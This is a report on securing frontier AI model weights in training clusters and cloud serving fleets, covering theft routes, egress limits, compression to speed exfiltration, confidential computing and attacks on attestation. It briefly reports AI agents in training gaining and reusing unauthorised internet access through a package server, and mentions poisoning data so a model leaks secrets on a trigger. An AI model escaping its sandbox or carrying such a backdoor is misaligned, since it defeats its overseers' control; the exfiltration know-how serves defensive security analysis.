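Training code and data are more useful to protect, because a thief with only the weights can run and adapt a model but cannot easily repeat the work that produced it. RAND gave data less attention than weights because developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who can sell it to others. That reasoning applies less well to a model like Mythos Preview, because Anthropic trained it partly on private datasets and text generated by other models, which a rival cannot simply download.

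### Research methods

The methods behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, can be worth more than the model. Some apply to the main training run, some to the later stages that make a model more useful, and some to running the finished model efficiently. Their study drew on a May 2025 workshop with twenty experts, interviews and published cases.

Better methods reduce the computing a developer needs. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing as its rival to get the same result. Stealing the rival's methods could remove most of that disadvantage.

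Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a stolen method gives a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it in one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. To do so, they would have needed chips, data and good engineers. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to governments and large companies, and developers would build an SL5 cluster to defend against governments.

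A secure cluster protects only some of these methods, because researchers also remember them and record them in documents and messages. The workshop's experts were most worried about spies and indiscreet employees. They thought even amateurs could carry out several kinds of attack, such as using exposed passwords.

The study therefore sets out five separate security levels for insights, which add to the measures for weights. Many of the added measures apply far from the cluster. Level 3 bans personal devices for AI research, level 4 restricts international travel, and level 5 ends remote work on the protected methods. From level 2 upwards, developers also divide knowledge among teams, so that fewer people can give away everything. According to the study, a developer could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more likely to go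 after the weights.

Some methods presumably reach the marketplaces too, because Amazon needs to know enough about the structure of Claude or GPT-6 Astra to run the model efficiently on its own machines. Amazon does not need to know how the developer trained it.

### Tampering during training

An intruder in a training cluster could change a model instead of stealing it. FAI lists sabotaged training runs, poisoned training data and altered checkpoints among the threats to data centres used for training, and finds that existing security standards do too little to protect checkpoints from tampering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an attacker could poison the data so that the finished model leaks a company's secrets when given a particular trigger.

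If someone alters the weights in the training cluster and nobody notices, the developer will copy the altered weights to every fleet, and every customer will use them. Altering the weights at a single site in a fleet affects only the customers whose requests go there. The developer or operator can also detect that change by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash of the original. This check can't detect changes made to the original before it was hashed.

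The training cluster needs protection against tampering however many copies of the model exist elsewhere, because a poorly secured copy does not give an attacker another way to tamper with the original. Securing the cluster is not enough, since an attacker can also plant bad data on public websites before the developer collects it.

A tampered model might also compromise its successor if it wrote training code or generated data for it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release, because companies use their best models to speed up research and shape what they build next.

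*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked possible work on AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. RAND's study of weights did not cover integrity, so a cluster's security level does not directly measure how well it resists tampering.

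### What a few weeks are worth

A thief who steals a model before its release has it while the developer's customers and most of its rivals are still using something weaker. A model stolen after release may soon be out of date. AWS offered Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, the month Anthropic launched it (AWS, 2026). By September AWS was offering Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a copy of Fable 5 stolen at launch would have been two versions behind five months later.

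The stolen model would still be as good at hacking as it was in June, but defenders would have had five months to fix the flaws it could find. This is why timing mattered so much for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to organisations that maintain important software so they could find and fix weaknesses. A thief who took it on 24 February could have started looking for the same weaknesses six weeks before that programme began.

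For any one model that the developer intends to sell, a secure cluster mostly just protects the weights until release, and six weeks is not long. A patient government could wait for the release and steal the same weights from a fleet.

But the developer is soon working on another model. Anthropic's three Fable releases came about eleven weeks apart on average. If its staff used each one for six weeks before release, as they did with Mythos Preview, the company had a better model than it was selling a little over half of the time. For much of the remaining time, it probably had an unfinished one. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it already expected more capable models "in the coming months" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A thief who relies on the fleets can get each model eventually but will keep falling behind.

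The wait can also be much longer than six weeks. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When researchers in that study were asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research, twenty gave a clear answer. Half of those twenty expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, in which case the marketplaces would never receive the strongest weights.

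Twenty opinions are weak evidence about the future, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also suggests that companies may hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors, and that this would make those models more attractive to thieves. A few weeks' lead would be worth more if the model made research much faster.

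The researchers also saw pressures to release models, including the money from selling a strong one. A developer that gives in to these pressures may have its best model in several fleets within weeks of finishing it, and a thief who can wait that long no longer has to break into the cluster to get the weights.

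## How could weights be stolen from a serving fleet?

To steal weights from a serving fleet, an intruder has to reach a machine or storage account where the weights are readable, then move about a terabyte out of the data centre before anyone stops the transfer. Selling a model to the public makes both steps easier, although a fleet is also easier to defend than a training cluster in a few ways.

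### A fleet and a cluster as targets

| | Dedicated training cluster | Serving fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Internet exposure | The developer can cut nearly all outside connections | Strangers send requests all day |
| Software that outsiders can reach | Very little, if few connections exist | Sign-in, billing, routing, screening and serving programs |
| Sites | Usually one or a few | Many, on several continents |
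| People with some access | The developer's researchers and engineers, plus the landlord's technicians | The cloud company's engineers, support staff and technicians, and sometimes the developer's staff |
| Rate of change | Research code changes daily, machines rarely | Models, chips and regions change within weeks |
| Normal outbound traffic | Small until the finished model leaves | Constant, and it grows with sales |

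*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers. The systems that face the outside world do much more in an AI data centre. A gateway receives customers' requests, passes them to the right servers and often records them, while other machines exchange data with outside storage. Each of these jobs gives an attacker something to probe. A cluster used only for training has no customers, so it doesn't need the gateway.

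According to *CloakLM*, a serving fleet is also more exposed than a training cluster because its weights stay the same. Weights change constantly during training, but once a model is on sale they stay unchanged in memory for long periods, so a thief can copy them piece by piece over weeks and still end up with pieces that fit together. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a training cluster also stores checkpoints, which don't change once saved.

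The fleet's main advantage is that each machine does a simple job, loading one file and answering requests in a fixed format. Researchers in a cluster, by contrast, run new code every day and sometimes need to open the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that the fleet's simpler work makes unusual behaviour easier to spot, though swings in customer demand could hide some of it.

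A training environment isn't automatically sealed either. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that AI agents OpenAI was training got internet access on 26 May 2026 through a server that was only supposed to supply them with software packages. OpenAI found and closed the route more than five weeks later, on 4 July, but by 8 July the agents were misusing the same server again. The article doesn't mention any loss of weights, but an outside attacker might have found the same route useful.

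### Ways to reach the weights

The cloud's administrative systems control who may read a file, use a key or start a machine. A marketplace stores weights in encrypted form, and a key service decrypts them for any software it authenticates. An intruder who can impersonate that software can get the weights decrypted without breaking the encryption.

Hackers have impersonated users on a major cloud before. In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the group had stolen a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to certify a user's identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire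 it in March 2021, but it was still valid in 2023. A second flaw made the key work for business and government accounts too, so the group could open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's hosted email service.

The board describes a theft of email, including about 60,000 messages from the State Department. Reading a mailbox is very different from copying a model out of a server's memory. But one stolen secret gave access to customers' email around the world, and a similar failure in the system that guards weights could expose every region of a fleet at once.

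The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body with members from industry, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence. As of March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. A developer whose model is on Bedrock has reason to worry, because it cannot enter the account that holds its weights and so may have no comparable logs.

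In a separate intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, hackers working for a different state reached highly sensitive corporate email accounts, source code and internal systems. The board did not list any customer's model among what they reached. Source code and internal email can still help an attacker plan the next break-in, since they show how a cloud works and who runs it.

Administrators can also restart a server or update its built-in software remotely through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that servers normally have. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers who take over this controller can get beneath the operating system, where many security tools can't detect them. Some changes at that level survive even when the operator wipes the disks and reinstalls all the software.

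The serving software is closer to customers, and it holds readable weights. If a flaw let a customer's request run code inside that software, the customer could read whatever the software can, including the weights. A careful operator puts other programs between customers and the serving software, and gives the serving software as few permissions as possible. This protection is hard to maintain because the operator has to add new models and chips within weeks, and each change could introduce a mistake.

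Much of this software comes from suppliers or from volunteers who publish it for free. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious component in the supply chain of PyTorch, one of the most widely used programs for building AI models. Hardware can also be compromised before it is delivered, and Guo and Tomlinson think the rush for AI chips has left the chip supply chain poorly secured. A fleet that runs on several kinds of chip has more suppliers to check, but training clusters use many of the same suppliers, so one compromised supplier could give attackers a way into both.

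### Neighbours, support staff and technicians

A cloud company that rents machines to many customers has to keep those customers separate. It may give each one a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, or only a container, which shares more of the underlying system. Nanos and colleagues tested such partitions between April and July 2026 on 32 clusters from 25 providers, most of them neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.

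The testers exploited only misconfigurations and publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. On several systems, they broke out of their own container and took control of the virtual machine running it. On others, they could see information about other customers, including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, one customer could run programs in another customer's part of the cluster, which the testers confirmed using two accounts of their own. They do not report copying anyone's weights, though one of the exposed customers was a company that sells access to open models.

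The article discusses results for one hyperscaler, Azure, and is not a test of Bedrock or Vertex AI. Azure passed all four version checks in one comparison, although it was running an outdated Nvidia driver in some of the environments tested. The neoclouds' failures could still matter for frontier models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent chips from neoclouds. Frontier developers usually rent whole machines there and generally limit the neocloud's staff to reading information from its own systems.

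A customer who rents a whole machine does not share it with other customers, but changes made by earlier customers can remain. Some network cards contain a complete small computer, and Nanos and colleagues found at least one machine on which a customer could have altered that computer. Wiping the server's disks does not undo such a change, so the next customer could inherit it.

Support staff have legitimate access, or can ask for it, because someone has to repair a service when it fails. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain sensitive cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers and carried out their instructions, but often lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a harmful one. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China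 for this work. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

Disk encryption does not help against technicians who can get at a machine while it is running. *CloakLM* cites research in which someone watching the link between a server's main processor and its accelerator reconstructed a neural network exactly. A fleet with dozens of buildings needs guards, cameras and trustworthy technicians in all of them. (How far hardware can protect weights from the people who run the machines is a separate question.)

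Neither the review board nor SemiAnalysis reports that anyone took a frontier model's weights in these cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed public case of such a theft anywhere by December 2025. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists breaches and outages from the weeks before 30 November 2026, including a breach of a US Air Force cloud service, and describes none of them as a theft of weights.

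### Getting a terabyte out

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. An intruder could send all of it out in about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, but at one megabit per second would have to stay hidden for about 93 days.

An egress limit, or cap on outgoing data, is meant to force a thief to copy the weights slowly. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced such limits and called them "preliminary" and experimental. Anthropic expected to tighten them until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed. Setting the limits had already helped by making staff find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

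This approach suits a training cluster because its staff need to send out measurements, logs and small files, and the developer can plan a single supervised export for the finished model. The limit is harder to set if one training run spans several data centres, because those sites exchange enormous amounts of data. The developer then has to treat the sites and the links between them as one protected area.

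In a serving fleet, a limit on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' traffic. If one group of chips writes 10,000 tokens a second for all its customers together, at about 4.5 bytes a token, it sends 0.36 megabits of text per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 257 days to send, so a strict limit around each group could work well. A limit only on the whole fleet's traffic would hardly slow a thief, because a thousand such groups together send 360 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in a little over six hours.

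Limits on every group may not prevent theft if an intruder controls many groups. All the groups hold the same file, so the intruder could leak a different part from each. Using 1% of the thousand groups' normal traffic, the intruder would need about 26 days to steal the whole file.

Real traffic is also larger and less regular than this example. Some models send images or sound, agents fetch web pages and files, and demand jumps when a customer launches a product. The operator has to set each limit above the highest normal traffic, so traffic is well below the limit the rest of the time. The operator also copies the full weights whenever it opens a region or replaces machines, so terabyte transfers inside the cloud's own network are routine.

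The developer may not be able to set egress limits either. On Bedrock, Amazon would have to set them. In 2025, Anthropic required outside partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. It named nine, including code review by several people and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. The list was not meant to be complete, so partners may have had egress limits anyway.

### Compressing the stolen file

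All these times are calculated for a thief who sends the weights at full size. Developers already compress models somewhat, but they stop before the model becomes slow or awkward to run. A thief can compress them much further, because the stolen file only has to be usable after the thief repairs it on their own machines. Brown and colleagues tested how much this shrinks the file and how much it helps the thief.

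In one threat model, an attacker has broken into a server remotely and can read the weights. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers to fake customer accounts. The longer this goes on, the more likely the defender is to notice.

The number of days needed to steal the weights is the size of the compressed file divided by the amount of hidden data that leaves each day. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights stored at two bytes each, the paper's highest estimates are that the attacker has 200,000 fake accounts and that hidden data makes up a tenth of each answer. The table applies the paper's formula to those figures, with and without the 32-fold compression the paper assumes.

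| What an average customer receives each day | Time to steal the full file | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus half an hour of sound | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

In the second row, compression cuts the time from months to days, which is the effect that Brown and colleagues emphasise. It also raises the chance of success. They assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so an attempt that lasts 6,000 days succeeds about once in 400 tries, while one that lasts 188 days succeeds 83% of the time. These results depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. If it were 1% a day, the 188-day attempt would succeed only 15% of the time.

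The table also shows that the type of output matters as much as the compression. A thief can smuggle very little data out through a fleet that sends only text, but a great deal more through one that sends images or sound.

The evidence for extreme compression is thinner. The main experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion numbers. The researchers cut its file from 16 bits per number to 1.15, about 14-fold (they describe it as 16-fold). They then trained it on roughly 0.01% as much text as in its original training to repair the damage. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they compressed it nearly 28-fold, the score fell to 48.4%. A model with seven billion numbers dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% after about tenfold compression, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training.

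Brown and colleagues suggest that thieves could compress bigger models 100-fold. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked well. Their ratios also assume that each weight starts at two bytes. A model already stored at one byte per weight can be compressed less, so the result of their main experiment would shrink the one-terabyte file about sevenfold, to 144 gigabytes. At one megabit per second, copying it out would take about 13 days instead of 93, which leaves a defender less time to notice the theft.

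The thief would also have to compress the weights on the victim's machines, and the extra work might reveal the theft. The calculation omits both this risk and the possibility that stealing faster makes detection more likely.

The researchers tried three ways of changing the weights to protect them. One, training a model to be harder to compress, helped by only 3 to 10%. Another, regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, was meant to stop a thief from combining pieces stolen at different times. The researchers could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

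The researchers preferred a hidden watermark that records when and where a particular copy of the weights was made. Adding it to one layer takes a fraction of a second, and it survived further training in their tests. A watermark cannot stop a theft, and they did not test whether a determined thief could remove it. But it would be particularly useful in a fleet, because a developer that gave each region a different mark could learn which region's copy had leaked.

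The simplest ordinary security measure they discuss is a strict upload limit. Another is to keep the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and sound, so that the machines with the most valuable weights would need to send out only text.

### Thefts that need no weights

Much of the reported crime against model marketplaces involves stolen credentials. A criminal who finds a company's API key can use Claude or GPT-6 Astra at that company's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes cases in which the bill exceeded $100,000 in a single day. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google and its security business Mandiant as saying that some victims' total charges reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

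Criminals resell access to AI models through hijacked cloud accounts. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that one service sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with nearly $1 million in costs. In several incidents, the intruders switched on cloud AI services that the victim had never enabled.

In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) count at least nine break-ins in October 2026 at companies whose tools help programmers build with AI. The intruders were looking for stored keys. In one case the researchers followed, someone used a stolen key to make about 800,000 calls to Bedrock in thirty hours. About 90% succeeded, partly because global routing spread the calls over many regions, which avoided each region's limits.

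Nobody in that case got closer to the weights, and the access ended once the victim cancelled the key. Such cases are better evidence of how customers protect their credentials than of how Amazon protects models, so counting them as breaches of a serving fleet would exaggerate the danger to weights.

Stolen access can still help someone distil a model. Two of the companies attacked in October, OpenCode and CommandCode, said this was the intruders' aim. A distilled model usually falls well short of the original, but distillation avoids nearly every defence that protects weights.

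An egress limit, for example, could not have stopped the thief in the Bedrock case without first stopping ordinary business. If each successful answer was 1,000 tokens long, the thief received about three gigabytes of text, roughly a three-hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and all of it left through the normal route for customers' answers. Developers and cloud companies therefore have to look for suspicious patterns of use, and Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording both requests and answers to find them.

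### The cloud companies' own defences

The hyperscalers have defended themselves against foreign intelligence services for much longer than AI developers have. Security researchers link the group behind the 2023 email theft to a 2009 campaign that targeted more than two dozen companies, including Google. Anthropic was founded in 2021. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, which would be 52 people in a company of 1,000. A hyperscaler can employ a whole team for a single problem, such as server firmware, sign-in systems or guarding buildings.

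Hyperscalers also get more outside help finding security flaws. Microsoft and Google offer over $100,000 for reports of the most serious flaws in their clouds, while Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud that paid for such reports at all. A developer that left the hyperscalers would have to build a worldwide fleet itself or rent from smaller companies, and tests by Nanos and colleagues suggest that renting could easily make the weights less safe.

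Microsoft's failures show that size and experience do not guarantee good security, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Its findings are also more than two years old, and Microsoft may have fixed much of what the board criticised.

For a young AI company, moving a model to a well-run hyperscaler could reduce the risk from criminals and careless mistakes, even though it adds copies of the weights. The benefit is less certain against a government willing to spend years on one target, because a hyperscaler gives it more systems to search for weaknesses and more employees to recruit. The hyperscaler's security team can keep strangers out of the building and the network, but the engineers who run the machines need some access.

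## Can hardware keep the cloud company's own staff out?

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and on the network, but not in the memory of the machines that serve the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs. The weights therefore stay readable in memory on machines that somebody has to administer.

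Cloud companies can limit what their administrators see by building servers that nobody can log in to, as Amazon does, or by using processors that block all other software on the machine, including the administrators', from accessing part of the memory.

### Servers that nobody can log in to

On an ordinary server, an administrator with full privileges can read anything in memory. Amazon's Nitro System, which AWS launched in 2017 and now uses for all its modern rented servers, has no such administrator. Separate cards handle storage and networking, and a security chip guards the server's built-in software against changes. A stripped-down hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers, manages the processor and memory. Staff can maintain a server only through a short list of remote commands, none of which can read a customer's data, as AWS vice president Anthony Liguori explains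 in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*.

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to check seven claims about this design. The claims include that no employee can log in to the underlying server, that every administrative command needs authorisation and is logged, and that the servers run only tested and signed software. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of NCC Group's report, Redford and Kuan (2023) found no gaps in the design and concluded that it fully supported all seven claims. They also described how AWS limits people who misuse genuine access, with permissions that expire after a short time and quotas on how many machines one person can affect.

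That conclusion covers only the design. Redford and Kuan interviewed Nitro's engineers and read AWS's documents, but they did no hands-on testing and did not check that the working system matched the plans. Their review excluded the hypervisor, the built-in software, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the buildings. It is good evidence that AWS did not plan a way in for its staff, but it provides very little evidence about bugs and none about what a technician could do by opening the server.

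Redford and Kuan also found that AWS's development process gave malicious employees, even those working on Nitro, no way to add unauthorised functions to the software. However, Amazon as a company can still authorise a change.

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about bugs in one part of the system. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. AWS has proved mathematically that this component keeps one customer's data away from everyone else, in a computer-checked proof of 330,000 lines (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). The proof covers the operations that start, run and stop a customer's virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. AWS offers the component on servers with its Graviton5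 processors, but Saidi does not say whether Bedrock runs on those servers.

Bedrock's inference engine, Mantle, applies the same approach to serving models. In December 2025, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explained that engineers had left all login tools off Mantle machines, and that Mantle accepts only signed software updates. The programs that handle weights must also produce a signed record of the software they are running. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models now run on Mantle, whichever of the two interfaces a customer uses.

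Most of what AWS promises about Mantle concerns customers' requests and answers, though AWS says in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by its security chief, that Mantle also protects model weights. The description of Mantle doesn't specify who decides which software is acceptable or who controls the keys to the weights. If Amazon does both, Anthropic is protected against a dishonest Amazon engineer but still has to trust Amazon as a company. AWS says that running its core services through restricted commands protects data even from coerced disclosure. That is plausible for the commands that exist today, but a company that signs its own software could, under enough pressure, sign a version with a new command.

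The nearest equivalents are Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines and Google's Confidential VMs with Confidential Space. These can use protections built into Intel and AMD processors, so the customer does not have to rely entirely on hardware designed by the cloud company.

### Releasing the key only to approved code

Confidential computing means running a program in an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Other software, including the operating system, cannot read the enclave's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there.

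Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer can use attestation to send weights to a cloud company that it does not trust:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in cloud storage. The key stays in a separate key service, with a rule about which program may receive it.
2. The cloud company starts the serving program in an enclave. As it starts, the hardware computes hashes of the program, the operating system and the start-up software.
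3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can unlock it.
4. The hardware puts the hashes and the public key into an attestation and signs it. The signature depends on a secret in the hardware, so ordinary software cannot forge it.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. If they match, it locks the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
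6. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the enclave and loads the model.

An administrator who copies the file from storage gets only encrypted data, and intercepting the key on its way to the enclave doesn't help. If the administrator alters the serving program so that it saves a copy of the weights, the program's hash changes and the key service does not release the key.

Developers can also turn these conditions into a signed file that travels with the model. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard ties each release of a key to one launch of one program, and that a developer can withdraw access later. (Withdrawal presumably stops future releases of the key. It cannot recover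 weights that someone has already copied.)

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 AI chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs as an ordinary program with made-up attestations, and its 91 tests check the standard's logic but not a real accelerator's signature.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

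| Design | Who should be unable to get the weights | Whom the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro and Mantle | Individual Amazon employees and other customers | Amazon, which designs the system and signs the software |
| Confidential computing, with the key under the developer's control | The cloud company's administrators and their software | The chip makers, the serving program's authors and anyone who can open the machine |
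| Confidential computing, with the key in the cloud company's key service | Administrators who cannot change the key service's rules | The same people, and the cloud company |
| CloakLM | Other customers and people tapping the machine's connections | Whoever controls the server's operating system and hypervisor |

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out a similar division of trust for its chips. The developer relies on the cloud company to start the machine correctly and keep it running, but does not give it the weights, their keys or access to decrypted memory. The cloud company can still switch the machine off, which would hurt the developer's business but would not help anyone steal the weights.

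Control of the key service matters most, because an enclave offers little protection if the cloud company can get the key another way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep it. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but someone who breaks into the developer's cloud account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could also bypass the rules, since it runs the service. (AWS says its staff have no technical means of getting into its key service, so this again comes down to trusting the company rather than its individual employees.)

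A developer can instead run a key service on its own machine. The cloud company then cannot change the rules, but the developer has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly, and both are hard. The third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as effectively making this necessary. Running it there is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage, and a key service that keeps its keys only in memory has to stay on all the time.

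An enclave also can't stop a customer's request from taking control of the serving program through a flaw in the program's code. Attestation proves only that the approved program is running, and Nvidia says its design does not protect against vulnerable serving code.

If Amazon builds the program, Anthropic cannot be sure that Amazon has not added a way to copy the weights, but if Anthropic builds it, Amazon's customers cannot be sure that their documents stay private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that both companies inspect the source code and then build it separately. If the build process is carefully designed, the two results should match bit for bit, so any difference reveals tampering.

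The key service must also stop accepting old versions of the program. Suppose engineers find a flaw and install a fixed version but leave the old version's hash on the approved list. An intruder could start the old version, let it receive the key and use the flaw to take the weights. If engineers update the fleet's software every few weeks, they soon have many old versions to track.

### Accelerators and the links between them

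Confidential computing began with ordinary processors, but a frontier model runs on accelerators, which are separate devices. Some accelerators, including the H100, can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally and attest to what they are running. In one common arrangement, the weights first go to an enclave on the main processor, which re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The developer then depends on both devices, because a flaw in the main processor's enclave exposes the weights even if the accelerator's protections work.

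Accelerators without these features can be attached to an enclave on the main processor, which then blocks other software from using them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement "not airtight" because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone who taps that connection could read them.

*CloakLM* explains that even a protected Nvidia accelerator controls which programs may read the weights in its memory but does not encrypt them, because decrypting them for every calculation would be far too slow. An attacker with the right equipment and access to the chip might therefore get around the controls. Attackers could also look for side channels, indirect clues such as timing that reveal something about protected data. Nvidia does not promise to protect against those either.

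Large models also need many accelerators at once. Nvidia encrypts the links between accelerators in a protected group, and *CloakLM* reports that the largest such group is one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. Traffic between racks uses other networks that this encryption does not cover. If a model is spread across several machines, a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for that model.

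This matters less for a model that fits in one rack. If each of the rack's 72 chips has at least 100 gigabytes of memory, the rack can hold more than seven terabytes, which is plenty for a one-terabyte model and its working data. But an operator may still spread a model over several racks for speed. Claude and Gemini also run on chips other than Nvidia's, where Nvidia's protections do not apply. Wilson says that AWS enforces confidentiality across its AI accelerators "by design", but doesn't explain how.

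Confidential computing also slows inference. *CloakLM* cites measurements of roughly 10 to 20% extra delay and says that most inference today runs without confidential computing.

### Attacks on protected memory

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine extract secrets from memory the processor was supposed to protect. A software attack on an older AMD chip followed in May 2026.

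| Attack | Access it needs | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | A low-cost device fitted inside the server, next to the memory | Secrets in protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | A device on the server's memory connection | Protected data in SGX, an older Intel enclave design, on servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A device on the connection to DDR5, a newer kind of memory | An Intel key used to vouch for attestations, and data in AMD's enclaves |
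| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (2026) | Software only | A root secret behind the chip's attestation key |

The most serious loss in this table is the Intel key that TEE.fail exposed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the paper on the AMD attack, reports that TEE.fail extracted the complete key. An attacker with such a key may be able to forge attestations. Pogorelec makes the same point about OPAQUE's standard, since a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an approved machine or a thief with a stolen key.

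A thief may be able to forge an attestation without touching the cloud company's machines. The thief could buy a server, take as long as needed to extract its attestation key, and separately steal the encrypted weights from cloud storage. If the key service accepts any genuine-looking attestation with the right hashes, it could then send the decryption key to the thief's server. Stealing the encrypted weights could be fairly easy, because developers might feel safe keeping them in less secure storage.

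As a defence, the key service could check where a machine is as well as what it is running. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that a confidential machine prove it is in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a second organisation, besides the chip maker, vouch for the machine. Both ideas would make a stolen key less useful. But if the second organisation is the cloud company, the developer has to trust the cloud company again.

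Nvidia says its design does not cover physical attacks. That is a reasonable limit for a chip maker, since Nvidia doesn't control the buildings that house its chips. *TEE Anchor* adds that attacks that require fitting a device to the machine are impossible without physical access, so guarded cloud data centres resist them better. AWS says its data centre staff must request time-limited access to a particular part of a building, and that no storage device leaves until AWS has wiped or destroyed it.

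These measures protect better against outsiders than against technicians, who have to open servers to replace broken parts. A technician would still have to fit the device unnoticed, probably after switching the server off, and then collect what it recorded. But in a large fleet, servers go offline for repairs every day. Developers must therefore rely on the cloud company's guards, cameras and vetting to protect them from its own technicians. RAND wanted enclaves at SL4 and SL5 to include protection against physical attack, but Nvidia's statement rules out such protection for its current design.

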